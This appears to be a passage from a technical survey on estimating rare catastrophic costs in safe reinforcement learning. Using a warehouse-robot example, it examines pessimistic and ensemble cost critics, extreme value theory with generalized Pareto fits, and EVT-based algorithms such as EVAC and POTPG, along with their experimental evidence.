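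The method comes with a theorem. With high probability, the failure probability after a policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2D) · γ · A / (1 − γ)².

Here χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimation. D limits how far the policy may move in one update, and A is the largest expected change in future failure, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. The theorem assumes that the update solves its constrained problem, but the algorithm solves it only approximately. Δ is also unknown, since measuring it requires the true values. If the critic's estimates are too low on average despite the extra term, Δ is negative and the bound rises.

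The last term is often very large. MICE has a bound on average cost that contains the same expression, and its experiments used D = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which make the term 1,400 times A. A probability cannot exceed 1, so unless overestimation offsets the term, the bound is informative only if A is below about 0.0007. Bharadhwaj and colleagues still report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods across five simulated robot domains. That is a useful reduction during training, but the theorem does not give the warehouse operator a number to rely on.

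### Upper estimates from several critics

Another approach adds the disagreement between several critics to the cost estimate as a safety margin. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use

Q_upper = Q_mean + k · SD,

where SD is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. Their algorithm, DRCORL, compares Q_upper with the cost limit to decide whether the next update should raise reward, reduce cost or balance the two. They argue that a reward critic can work well if it merely ranks actions correctly, whereas underestimating cost can make an unsafe policy appear to meet its limit.

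Even if SD matched the true size of the errors, the right k would depend on how much selection takes place. In the ten-action example, k = 1.54 brings the lowest estimate back to 10 on average, but it is still too low almost half the time. Keeping it at 10 or above in 95% of cases takes k = 2.57 with ten actions and 3.28 with 100. A robot with continuous controls has no fixed number of actions, so a given k corresponds to no known probability of error.

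The SD can also be much smaller than the error, because any error common to all critics cancels when the SD is calculated. Suppose five critics estimate 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 for an action whose true cost is 60. Their mean is 10 and their SD is 0.63, so k = 3 gives an upper estimate of 11.9. Adding more critics with the same shared error would make the SD more precise but leave the upper estimate about 48 too low.

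Critics can make the same errors because they share targets or because they share data. A buffer of 500 episodes has a 95% chance of containing no example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes. If the failure is missing but the buffer has plenty of other data on the same states, the critics will agree closely on a cost that leaves the failure out. Disagreement between critics can reveal unfamiliar actions, but it can miss rare harm from actions that the robot has taken thousands of times.

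### What disagreement detects

Hou and colleagues tested what affects disagreement among the cost critics in BCPPO (August 2026). The five critics share the same targets, but each randomly skips about a fifth of the samples in every training batch. The algorithm penalises actions on which the critics disagree, using a formula from option pricing for the expected amount by which a normal variable exceeds a reference level. Because the reference level moves with the critics' mean, the formula reduces to the standard deviation of the critics' estimates times a constant, about 0.0145 at the default settings. The tail level affects only this constant. Changing the tail level from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the penalty about 90 times weaker, so a more extreme tail level does not produce a more cautious policy.

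In one experiment, Hou and colleagues kept 15 trained policies fixed and trained new critics on recorded episodes, leaving out the 20% of steps with the largest observations. Control critics trained on the same number of steps, drawn from all regions. They then measured how well disagreement identified the missing region in separate episodes, using AUC, the probability that a random step from that region has higher disagreement than a random step from elsewhere. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.585 for the controls and 0.753 after the removal. When they defined the region by a random combination of state and action features, the AUC rose from 0.571 to 0.670. Adding noise to the controls' targets did not account for the difference, so disagreement does respond to missing data.

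Disagreement responded much less to error. Over 223,607 steps from the final policies of three tasks, its correlation with the size of the prediction error was −0.03, and it scored 0.52 at identifying the worst tenth of errors. It scored 0.87 at identifying steps with an artificial cost spike, but only 7 of the 15 policies had any such steps. These results support the paper's statement that disagreement is neither a tail probability nor an error bound.

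Shared targets may explain part of the gap. Removing the large-observation region raised the correlation between disagreement and error by only 0.003 when the critics learned from temporal-difference targets, but by 0.128 when they learned directly from complete episode costs. The random-feature region did not show this pattern, so the explanation remains tentative. The critics' predictions had an average pairwise correlation of 0.917, although the networks were not copies of one another. High correlation is natural among critics that predict the same quantity, and it does not show whether their common prediction is right.

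BCPPO's main comparison used 175 training runs to test seven methods on five tasks. No other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR(0.05) than BCPPO on any task. The tail measurement was coarse because each policy ran for only 20 test episodes, so its CVaR(0.05) came from a single episode. The penalty is inactive whenever the controller sets the weight on average cost to zero. That weight was positive in only 14% of logged updates, and in 0.1% on the Ant task, so the penalty can explain almost none of BCPPO's results on Ant.

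Shorter experiments without the penalty give a more direct view of its effect:

| Task | Return with penalty | Return without | CVaR(0.05) with penalty | CVaR(0.05) without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button1 | 16.3 | 15.1 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Push1 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.515 | 0.550 |
| Hopper | 851 | 534 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

These costs are averages per step over five training runs that varied widely. On Push1, the tail cost was slightly lower with the penalty than without it, but most of the return was lost. On Button1, the tail cost was higher with the penalty.

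### Pessimism without new experience

Pessimism has its strongest justification in offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed dataset and cannot discover its mistakes by acting. DRCORL trains its cost critic with a loss that subtracts α times the predicted cost of the policy's actions. With an exact fit for every state and action, each estimate would lie above its target by

(α/2) · π(a|s)/b(a|s),

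where b(a|s) is now the action's frequency in the dataset. Unlike the extra term in Conservative Safety Critics, this margin is never negative. It is largest for actions that the policy favours and the dataset rarely contains, which protects against the underestimates that selection would otherwise exploit. But it depends only on how often the action occurs, so two equally common actions receive the same margin even if one of them occasionally causes a disaster. The margin also starts from the target, which may itself be too low.

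*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism more selectively. It generates additional state-action pairs with a model of the dataset, and a classifier marks those that appear unsafe or unlike the data. Training then raises the estimated cost and lowers the estimated reward of the marked pairs. The classifier learns what is unsafe from the worst discounted cost over a limited number of later steps in recorded episodes. It can therefore flag a state that leads to danger several steps later, but it has no examples of kinds of harm that are absent from the dataset.

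Guo and colleagues compared DRCORL with other offline methods, including CPQ, which assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions and learns reward only from actions it considers safe. They scaled costs so that 1 is the limit, and scaled returns by the range in the dataset:

| Task | Imitation: return | Imitation: cost | CPQ: return | CPQ: cost | DRCORL: return | DRCORL: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
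| Ant | 0.99 | 4.36 | −1.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 | 19.04 | 0.71 | 14.70 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.76 | 12.14 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 0.78 | 5.38 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Imitating the dataset exceeded the cost limit on every task. CPQ met the limit on three, but on Ant and Walker2d it lost nearly all the useful return. On HalfCheetah, its return was about a quarter lower than imitation's, and its cost was still almost 15 times the limit.

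DRCORL stayed within the limit on all four tasks and kept most of the return. Its cost critics are pessimistic, but it also penalises the policy for moving away from the behaviour in the dataset, so the policy has fewer unfamiliar actions with underestimated costs to choose from. Guo and colleagues did not test pessimism and the penalty separately, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from pessimism. They also report average costs, which do not measure the tail.

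## How does extreme value theory estimate costs rarer than any observed, and when does it apply?

Extreme value theory gives a way to estimate how often an episode's cost will exceed 150, whereas pessimism only makes cost estimates more cautious. The method fits a curve to the highest costs in a sample and extends it to costs too rare to appear there. A theorem from the 1970s explains why one family of curves suits many different distributions. A robot's episode costs meet the theorem's conditions only roughly, even while the policy stays fixed, so the extended curve is an approximation and may not be good enough.

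### The theorem

Choose a threshold u. A cost above u is an exceedance, and the amount C − u by which it lies above the threshold is its excess. The distribution of excesses is

F_u(y) = P(C − u ≤ y, given that C > u).

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes what happens to this distribution as u rises. For a wide class of cost distributions, F_u comes ever closer to a generalized Pareto distribution, or GPD:

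G(y; σ, ξ) = 1 − (1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ), or 1 − e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. In symbols, there is a positive function σ(u) for which

the largest value of | F_u(y) − G(y; σ(u), ξ) | over all y → 0 as u → x*,

where x* is the highest possible cost, or infinity if cost has no upper limit. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, build a training algorithm on this result.

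The theorem applies to a cost distribution if, as n grows, the highest of n independent costs drawn from it, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution that is not a single point. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit Pickands with proving that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, notes that all common continuous distributions satisfy it. The warehouse robot's cost is a count, so its distribution is discrete and this remark does not cover it.

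The GPD arises as the limit because of a property called threshold stability. If excesses over u follow a GPD, then excesses over any higher threshold u′ also follow a GPD, with the same ξ and scale σ + ξ·(u′ − u). Any limiting shape must have this property, because raising an already very high threshold cannot change the limit.

When ξ is below zero, the model gives no probability to costs above u + σ/|ξ|. Costs spread evenly over a range, for example, have ξ = −1. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, so the probability of exceeding a value falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every further σ. When ξ is above zero, the tail has no end and eventually falls like x^(−1/ξ). Doubling an already very high cost then makes it about 32 times less likely to be exceeded if ξ = 0.2, but only about four times less likely if ξ = 0.5. From ξ = 0.5 upwards the variance is infinite. From ξ = 1 the mean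 is infinite too, and so is every CVaR, as Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) point out in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*.

### From the curve to a quantile and a CVaR

Write ζ for P(C > u), the share of episodes above the threshold. If the GPD holds above u, then for any x above u

P(C > x) = ζ · (1 + ξ·(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives the quantile:

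q(p) = u + (σ/ξ) · ((ζ/p)^ξ − 1).

By threshold stability, excesses over q(p) follow a GPD with scale σ + ξ·(q(p) − u). The mean of a GPD is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so

CVaR(p) = q(p) + (σ + ξ·(q(p) − u)) / (1 − ξ).

When ξ = 0, the formulas become q(p) = u + σ·ln(ζ/p) and CVaR(p) = q(p) + σ. All of these formulas hold only when p is smaller than ζ, and the CVaR formula holds only when ξ is also below 1.

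The same reasoning gives the share of the worst outcomes that are worse than CVaR. Putting the mean σ/(1 − ξ) into the GPD gives

P(Y > mean) = (1 + ξ/(1 − ξ))^(−1/ξ) = (1 − ξ)^(1/ξ).

The share of costs beyond the VaR that exceed the CVaR doesn't depend on σ or on the threshold. It is 50% for ξ = −1, 37% for ξ = 0, 33% for ξ = 0.2 and 25% for ξ = 0.5, and falls to zero as ξ approaches 1. With a heavy tail, a few enormous costs therefore account for much of the CVaR. A small sample usually contains none of them, and its average is then too low.

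### The warehouse robot, step by step

Suppose the operator fixes the robot's policy, runs 2,000 episodes and records the total cost of each. A procedure called peaks over threshold can estimate the tail from these costs.

The operator first chooses a threshold, here u = 25. Costs exceed 25 in 100 of the episodes, so the estimate of ζ is 0.05. Subtracting 25 from each of those costs gives the excesses. Suppose they have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 12.9.

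The next step is to fit the GPD. Maximum likelihood searches numerically for the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. A quicker alternative, which Davar and colleagues also describe, matches the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses:

ξ = (S² − Ȳ²)/(2S²), and σ = Ȳ·(S² + Ȳ²)/(2S²).

Here Ȳ = 10 and S² = 166.7, which gives ξ = 0.2 and σ = 8. The moment formula always gives ξ below 0.5, because S² − Ȳ² is smaller than S². It would therefore underestimate how heavy a tail with ξ = 0.7 is, which matters for safety. Suppose maximum likelihood also gives ξ = 0.2 and σ = 8 for the robot.

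The operator can now extrapolate. At p = 0.0001 the ratio ζ/p is 500, and 500^0.2 = 3.466, so

q(0.0001) = 25 + 40 × 2.466 = 124 (rounded), and CVaR(0.0001) = 124 + (8 + 0.2 × 98.6)/0.8 = 158.

According to the fitted curve, the sample had only an 18% chance of containing any cost above 124. The estimate therefore depends mostly on costs between 25 and about 90 and on the assumption that the same curve continues above that range.

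### From an estimate to an upper bound

The last step is to find how far sampling error could have moved the estimate. For ξ above −0.5, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. With 100 exceedances this is 0.12, so a 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.04 to 0.44. Keeping σ at 8 and changing only ξ gives these results at p = 0.0001:

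| ξ | Quantile | CVaR | Share of the worst outcomes above CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 69 | 75 | 37% |
| 0 | 75 | 83 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 124 | 158 | 33% |
| 0.44 | 287 | 507 | 27% |

The quantile varies by a factor of four and the CVaR by almost seven. With ξ = −0.04, the modeled cost cannot exceed 225, while with ξ = 0.44, costs above 287 occur once in 10,000 episodes. One hundred exceedances are too few to distinguish between these two values of ξ.

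The table illustrates sensitivity, but its rows don't form a proper interval. Both σ and ξ are estimated from the same excesses, and samples that give too high a ξ tend to give too low a σ. The correlation between their errors is about −0.65 in this example. A standard approximation that accounts for this correlation gives the quantile a standard error of 36 and a symmetric 95% interval of 52 to 195. The lower end is implausible, because the fitted curve puts about eight of the 2,000 observed costs above 52, but if 52 were the true quantile, an average of only 0.2 would exceed it.

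A profile likelihood interval avoids this problem. For each candidate value of the quantile, we find the best-fitting pair of σ and ξ that produces it, and keep the candidate if the pair's log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best fit overall. If the excesses were spread exactly as the fitted GPD predicts, the interval would run from about 85 to 300. It extends much further above 124 than below because the data limit how light the tail can be more tightly than how heavy it can be.

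The operator needs only an upper bound. For a one-sided 95% bound, the permitted drop in log-likelihood is 1.35, which gives a bound of about 250. The point estimate of 124 is below the operator's limit of 150, but it is not a tail bound, because a point estimate will be too low in roughly half of all samples. The bound of 250 allows for sampling error and is above the limit, so it does not support the claim that cost exceeds 150 in at most one episode in 10,000. There are too few exceedances to confirm that claim or rule it out.

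Even this bound assumes that costs above 25 follow the GPD exactly. The interval narrows as exceedances accumulate, whether or not that assumption is true.

### Choosing the threshold

The theorem concerns thresholds near the top of the distribution, where there are almost no data. Raising the robot's threshold from 25 to 40 would leave about 20 exceedances and increase the standard error of ξ to 0.27. Lowering it would add exceedances but risk bias, because they would include ordinary episodes that may follow a different curve.

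Analysts often look for a suitable threshold with a plot of the mean excess. If the GPD holds above u, the mean excess over a higher threshold u′ is

(σ + ξ·(u′ − u)) / (1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in u′. For the robot it rises from 10 at a threshold of 25 to 20 at a threshold of 65. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold beyond which the plot is roughly straight. Refitting the GPD at several thresholds is a useful second check, because the estimates of ξ should then agree within their errors. Both checks become unreliable where they matter most. Only about three of the 2,000 episodes would cost more than 65, so the right-hand end of the plot would depend on three numbers.

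Nobody can inspect such plots at every update of a learning agent, so Davar and colleagues automate the choice of threshold. Their program checks a list of candidates with the Anderson–Darling test, which measures fit with extra weight on the ends of a distribution, and picks the lowest threshold with an adequate fit. If no threshold passes, the program averages the worst observed costs instead. It also keeps ξ away from 1 to prevent extremely large CVaR estimates. Restricting ξ is sensible for stable training, but it would undermine a safety claim because it lowers the estimate when the data suggest the heaviest tails.

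Passing the test also does not establish that the excesses follow a GPD, as Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) stress in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. They prove that the moment-based CVaR estimate converges to the true value, but the proof assumes an exact GPD above the threshold, ξ below 0.5 and a number of exceedances that grows without limit. With 100 exceedances, a test has little power to detect a moderate misfit, and it cannot detect one that begins beyond the highest observed cost.

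Troop and colleagues try to correct the bias instead of avoiding it. They separate the error from using a GPD for a tail that isn't one from the error in σ and ξ that results from fitting them to such data. For high thresholds, the first error in CVaR is approximately

σ(u) · A · K(ζ/p).

Here A measures how far the tail is from its limiting shape at the threshold, and K depends on ξ, on how fast A shrinks, and on the distance of the extrapolation. With ξ = 0.2 and a tail whose A shrinks in proportion to ζ, K for the robot is about twice as large at p = 0.0001 as at p = 0.001, so the same slight misfit at the threshold causes about twice as much error.

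Troop and colleagues estimate A from the data to obtain a corrected CVaR and a confidence interval whose coverage becomes correct as the sample grows. They note that the standard peaks-over-threshold estimate had no performance guarantee unless one assumed an exact GPD. Their correction applies only to tails with ξ between 0 and 1, which have no upper limit, so it does not apply to the warehouse robot's cost, which has one.

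### Bounded and discrete costs

The robot's episode cost cannot exceed 1,000, so a positive ξ, which describes a tail with no upper limit, cannot be correct across the whole tail. Keswani and colleagues motivate their algorithm partly by heavy-tailed risk, but strictly speaking, no task with a fixed number of steps and a bounded cost per step has a heavy tail. A positive ξ can still describe an intermediate range in which the probability of higher costs falls more slowly than exponentially.

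How much the upper limit matters depends on the fit. With σ = 8 and ξ = 0.2, the curve gives costs above 1,000 a probability of about 5 in a billion, and removing these impossible costs lowers CVaR(0.0001) by about 0.01. With ξ = 0.44, the probability is about 6 in a million, and counting every cost above 1,000 as exactly 1,000 lowers the CVaR from 507 to about 463. Applying the known maximum is easy and can only improve the upper estimate, but it cannot correct the curve below 1,000, where the robot's movements may limit costs to much lower values. For example, a robot that always leaves an aisle after 200 steps might rarely incur a cost above 200, and a curve fitted to costs between 25 and 90 would not reflect that change.

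The robot's cost is also a whole number. The highest of n observations can have a limiting distribution only if, far into the tail, the probability of each value becomes negligible compared with the probability of exceeding it. Geometric and Poisson counts fail this condition even though they have no upper limit. A count with a maximum always fails it, because the maximum has a positive probability and no value can exceed it. Strictly, then, the theorem does not apply to the warehouse robot. The GPD is still a reasonable smooth approximation over a range that contains many possible values, but this justification is empirical and weaker than a limit theorem.

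With σ = 8 and steps of 1, rounding does little harm. The lowest cost above 25 is 26, so a continuous GPD fitted to excesses of 1, 2, 3 and so on treats every excess as about half a step too large on average. A discrete tail model removes this error by giving each whole number the probability of the interval below it:

P(excess = j) = G(j; σ, ξ) − G(j − 1; σ, ξ), for j = 1, 2, 3, …

With the robot's values, 12% of exceedances would have a cost of exactly 26. The discrete model handles repeated values properly, but it extrapolates with the same curve, so it has the same weakness beyond the data.

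Extreme value theory does not help when cost takes very few values. For example, the 0-or-1 failure costs that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used include no moderately high values to extrapolate from. An engineer could record a graded quantity instead, such as the smallest distance to a person, and fit its tail. This works only if near misses and collisions have the same causes.

### Dependence between observations

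The likelihood and the standard error (1 + ξ)/√k both assume independent exceedances, but steps within an episode are far from independent. A robot that is too close to a person at one step is probably still too close at the next, and a critic's predictions of future cost at neighbouring steps cover almost the same future.

Suppose an engineer fits the GPD to critic predictions from 100,000 steps and finds 10,000 exceedances. With ξ = 0.2, the formula gives a standard error of 0.012. But the steps come from only 100 episodes. If each episode contributes roughly one independent piece of information about the tail, the standard error is closer to 0.12, ten times larger. The mistake is hard to notice because the estimate may look stable.

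For systems that run without breaks, the usual remedy is declustering, which treats exceedances separated by less than a chosen gap as one cluster and fits the GPD to the highest value in each. Insurance claims can also cluster. Smith and Weissman describe 15 years of large claims by an oil company, in which several claims sometimes arose from one event, and grouping those claims reduced 425 records to 393. For the robot, declustering discards most of the data, and the result depends on the chosen gap. Cluster peaks also measure the worst moment of an incident, whereas the operator's requirement limits the total cost over an episode.

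Using whole episodes as units fits the requirement better. Each episode supplies one total cost, which already reflects any dependence between its steps. This reduces the sample from two million steps to 2,000 totals. The totals must also be independent, which fresh starts in a simulator can ensure but a real warehouse may not. If the 2,000 episodes come from ten shifts with different crowds, episodes from the same shift will have similar costs. The sample then contains less information than 2,000 independent episodes, and ten shifts provide little evidence about the rare shift that is much busier. Statisticians can let σ and ξ vary with measured conditions or drift over time, but each added parameter makes the extrapolation less certain.

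### Failures that leave no trace

Extrapolation assumes that the causes of moderately high costs also produce the extreme ones. In a warehouse, costs between 25 and 90 may come from crowded aisles, while the worst episodes come from a sensor fault that leaves the robot standing beside a worker.

Suppose the fault occurs once in 5,000 episodes and always produces a cost of 600. The true quantile at p = 0.0001 is then 600. A sample of 2,000 episodes has a 67% chance of containing no fault, in which case the operator gets the same estimate of 124 and upper bound of 250 as before. Neither the mean excess plot nor the Anderson–Darling test can reveal the problem, because the observed excesses do follow a GPD.

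If one fault does occur, the fit changes abruptly. Replacing an average excess by one of 575 raises the moment estimate of ξ from 0.20 to 0.46 and the estimated quantile from 124 to about 330. That quantile is still far below 600 because a single smooth curve cannot represent two separate causes. The theorem still holds, but only for sufficiently high thresholds, which in this example would have to lie above the whole range of ordinary crowding.

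Smith and Weissman report that the largest of the oil company's 393 claims made up 26% of the total value, and the ten largest made up 55%. They ask whether the largest claims are outliers that need separate analysis, and whether the seven types of claim, which include fire, cargo and aviation, follow different distributions. The average fire claim was about four times the average hull claim, but only two claims were for aviation, too few to estimate a tail for that type.

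An operator who knows the causes of harm can follow the same approach and fit a separate tail for each one, weighted by how often the cause occurs. Engineers can also trigger known faults and measure the resulting costs. Neither method covers a cause that nobody has thought of. If a failure has not occurred in 2,000 episodes, its frequency could still be as high as 0.0015 per episode at 95% confidence, 15 times the operator's permitted rate. Changing the threshold or the estimator does not lower this bound.

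### How many episodes does extrapolation need?

The usual argument for the GPD is that it needs far less data than counting rare events. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) tested this claim by asking how many independent observations are needed to estimate a tail probability p to within 10% with 95% confidence. Counting takes roughly 480/p observations, or 4.8 million episodes at p = 0.0001.

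Knowing the type of distribution in advance greatly reduces the required sample size. It then grows only in proportion to log(1/p) for Gaussian costs with an unknown mean and a known variance, and to the square of log(1/p) for exponential and simple Pareto distributions. But choosing the wrong type can make the estimate badly wrong. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, the data have a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A fitted Gaussian gives a probability of about 4 in a million of exceeding 16.3, while a GPD fitted to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times higher.

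For the GPD, their theoretical sample size contains the term

(log(1/p)/δ)^((1 + 2ξ)/ξ),

where δ is the permitted relative error. The exponent is 4 when ξ = 0.5 and 7 when ξ = 0.2. Since such theoretical limits are often loose, Ahn and colleagues also ran simulations. They drew samples from an exact GPD with ξ = 0.5, fitted the curve and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each setting. For probabilities of about one in a million or larger, fitting the GPD took more observations than counting. The warehouse robot's p = 0.0001 lies well within this range.

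The result was worse when the tail only approximated a GPD. Ahn and colleagues used a density proportional to (log(1 + x)/(1 + x))³ and tried many thresholds. At a probability of about one in a million, the estimate was still not within 10% of the truth after more than a billion observations, while by their formula counting would have needed about 480 million. They describe this experiment only briefly, without detailed results, so it deserves less weight than the main simulation.

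These findings depend partly on how the curve was fitted. Ahn and colleagues estimated ξ with an adaptive Hill estimator, which uses ratios between the highest observations, and σ with a robust average called the median of means. The Hill estimator suits a pure power law, which a GPD resembles only far out in the tail. Maximum likelihood uses the excesses more efficiently. If the robot's costs followed an exact GPD above 25, with σ = 8 and ξ = 0.2, the standard large-sample formulas imply that maximum likelihood would need about 66,000 exceedances, or 1.3 million episodes, for the same accuracy. That is fewer than counting requires, but not the large saving that makes extrapolation attractive. A better estimator also cannot remove the error that arises when the tail is not a GPD.

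The operator only needs to show that q(0.0001) is at most 150, which is a less strict standard than a relative error of 10%. If the estimates of σ and ξ stayed at 8 and 0.2, the one-sided 95% profile bound would fall to 150 with about 800 exceedances, which means 16,000 episodes. Counting would require about 30,000 episodes with no cost above 150. Extrapolation would roughly halve the number of episodes, but it assumes that one curve describes the robot's costs from 25 to 150.

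## How has extreme value theory been built into reinforcement learning, and what did the experiments show?

The warehouse operator could fit a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to 2,000 episodes from one fixed policy. A learning agent's policy changes at every update, so the agent must re-estimate the tail each time, sometimes from only 20 costs. Researchers have fitted the GPD inside the critic, to the future costs it predicts, or separately, to the total costs of sampled episodes. As with the Gaussian critic, either kind of estimate can improve training without being accurate, so safer behaviour is weak evidence that the estimated tail is right.

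### A GPD inside the critic

Somavaji, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed the Extreme Valued Actor-Critic (EVAC) in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*. They used tasks with a single reward and no separate cost, and reversed the sign of the reward so that very bad outcomes lie in the upper tail. The reversed reward serves as a cost.

EVAC starts from a quantile critic and splits its predicted distribution at tail level 0.04. The critic's quantiles describe the lower 96%. Above the split, the algorithm learns a scale σ(s, a) and a shape ξ(s, a), so every state and action has its own GPD. Each training update then has five steps:

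1. For the next state s′ and action a′, draw a value from the predicted distribution. With probability 0.96 it comes from the quantiles below the split. With probability 0.04 it is q(0.04) plus a random excess from the GPD.
2. Multiply the value by γ and add the observed cost c. The result is the training target.
3. Adjust the critic's quantiles for s and a with the usual asymmetric loss.
4. Draw values from the critic's own quantiles above the split, subtract q(0.04), and adjust σ and ξ to make these excesses more probable.
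5. Change the policy to lower the CVaR(0.05) calculated from the critic's distribution.

A quantile critic's highest prediction caps its targets. The first step removes this cap, because a GPD with ξ ≥ 0 has no upper limit. The fourth step fits the GPD to the critic's predictions instead of observed totals, so the GPD can smooth and extend the critic's tail, but it will also reproduce any errors in that tail.

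Somavaji and colleagues prove that the update converges for a fixed policy. The proof splits a distribution into its exact body and tail, so it does not account for the error from approximating the tail with a fitted generalized Pareto distribution (GPD).

They also argue that the GPD makes extreme quantiles less noisy. An ordinary estimate of q(p) from N samples has a variance of about

p·(1 − p) / (N·f²),

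where f is the probability density at q(p). If ζ is the share of outcomes above the split, their formula for the GPD version comes to

p·(ζ − p) / (N·f²).

With ζ = 0.04 and p = 0.01, the second variance is 33 times smaller than the first. But N counts all samples in the first formula and only excesses in the second, and collecting N excesses takes 25N samples. For the same total number of samples, the reduction is 24%. It comes from treating the threshold as known exactly, and the second formula doesn't use the GPD's shape.

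A correct GPD reduces noise if the fit uses its shape. With ξ = 0.2, the standard large-sample formulas for maximum likelihood give a variance about 23% lower at p = 0.01 and 36% lower at p = 0.001. These reductions are useful but far smaller than 33-fold.

### What the EVAC experiments measured

Somavaji and colleagues modified three locomotion tasks so that some behaviour carried an occasional penalty. On HalfCheetah, for example, each step above a set speed had a 5% chance of a penalty of 50. They compared EVAC with three algorithms that use quantile critics without a GPD, and trained five agents per method for 100,000 steps. The failure rate in the table is the percentage of steps that a trained agent spent in the penalised region. "Best other" is the best result among the other three algorithms.

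| Task | EVAC failure rate | Best other | EVAC return | Best other | EVAC distance | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9 | 16.6 | 1,502 | 1,522 | 14.9 | 37.6 |
| Hopper | 3.7 | 11.1 | 257 | 374 | 0.6 | 28.8 |
| Walker2d | 3.0 | 14.8 | 173 | 588 | 3.3 | 22.0 |

EVAC avoided the penalised region much better than the other three methods on all three tasks. On Hopper and Walker2d it also had the lowest return of the four, so some of its caution reduced performance. In a navigation task with one large hazard between the start and the goal, the EVAC agents never entered the hazard, while the others spent 11% to 18% of their steps in it. With several small hazards and a 3% chance of a penalty, EVAC agents spent 2.6% of their steps in hazards, compared with 13% or more for the others.

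The penalties were common by the warehouse operator's standard. At a 5% chance per step, an agent that spends 100 steps in the region has a 99.4% chance of at least one penalty, so training supplies plenty of examples. On HalfCheetah, EVAC's failure rate rose from 1.1% to 2.9% to 6.4% as the chance of a penalty per step fell from 10% to 5% to 3%. The experiments tested no lower rates, so they give little idea of what would happen with a harm that occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

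The last two columns of the table come from a more direct test of the critic. Somavaji and colleagues fixed the starting state, ran each trained policy repeatedly, and compared the discounted returns with the distribution the critic predicted for that state. The distance is the average absolute difference between the predicted and observed quantiles over all levels. EVAC had the smallest distance on every task, which is good evidence that its critic described the overall distribution well.

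The evidence about the tail is weaker. If every quantile in the worst 1% of outcomes were wrong by 100, the distance would rise by only 1. Each method also predicted the returns of its own policy, and a cautious policy's returns may be easier to predict. On Hopper, EVAC's predicted and observed returns were both about 129 to 130, so there was hardly any tail to estimate.

Somavaji and colleagues also report CVaR, but they calculate it from the critic's quantiles, using the same formula that the policy optimises. Here CVaR is the average return in the worst 5% of outcomes, so higher is better. Moving the split on HalfCheetah from tail level 0.04 to 0.10 raised the failure rate from 3% to 35%, yet the reported CVaR improved from 157 to 184. The figure of 184 looks impossible, because the average of the worst outcomes cannot exceed the average of all outcomes. Average return at the 0.10 level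 was 947 over 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a discounted return of about 95 if the reward was spread evenly. The critic was probably much too optimistic at that level, so its CVaR is a poor measure of actual harm.

*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar design to financial hedging, in which a trader buys and sells assets to offset possible losses on others. A simulated trading desk holds options that customers have ordered, and once a day for 30 days the agent decides how much of the resulting risk to remove. The training targets combine the critic's quantiles for ordinary outcomes with draws from a heavy-tailed GPD for the worst ones. Malekzadeh and colleagues report better estimates of extreme quantiles and CVaR than the same algorithm without the GPD, along with higher and less variable profit.

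The paper describes the GPD draws as supplementary data for the rare outcomes. The draws give the quantile loss more high targets, but they come from a fitted curve and contain no new market events. If the fitted GPD is wrong, a thousand draws from it would make the critic's estimates err more consistently.

### Fitting whole episodes

Davar and colleagues' algorithm, POTPG (peaks-over-threshold policy gradient), estimates CVaR without a critic. It runs a batch of episodes under the current policy, fits a GPD to the highest total costs and calculates CVaR from the fit. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, runs another batch with the same random numbers and the same threshold, and calculates CVaR again. The difference shows whether to raise or lower that parameter. After repeating this for every parameter, the algorithm updates the policy. Each fit therefore uses the total cost of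 an episode, which is the quantity of interest, and fresh on-policy data.

The threshold search tries 20 candidates, from the cost that 21% of episodes exceed to the cost that 2% exceed. Among so many Anderson–Darling tests, some will give misleading results by chance. The program therefore considers the tests together. If P_i is the p-value of the test at the i-th threshold, counting from the lowest, it calculates

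W_k = (1/k) · Σ −ln(1 − P_i), summed over i = 1 to k.

Low p-values indicate poor fits and keep W_k small. The program finds the highest threshold at which W_k is below a chosen significance level, rejects that threshold and all lower ones, and uses the next higher threshold.

Davar and colleagues' published procedure falls back to averaging the worst observed costs in fewer cases than their description suggests. It does so only when the fitted ξ exceeds 0.9 at every threshold, which is when the tail appears heaviest and an average of a few observed costs is least reliable. If the tests reject all 20 candidate thresholds, the program uses the highest one rather than falling back. The procedure never falls back with the moment estimator, which always gives ξ below 0.5.

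The first experiment had a known answer. The total cost followed an exact GPD whose scale depended on one policy parameter θ:

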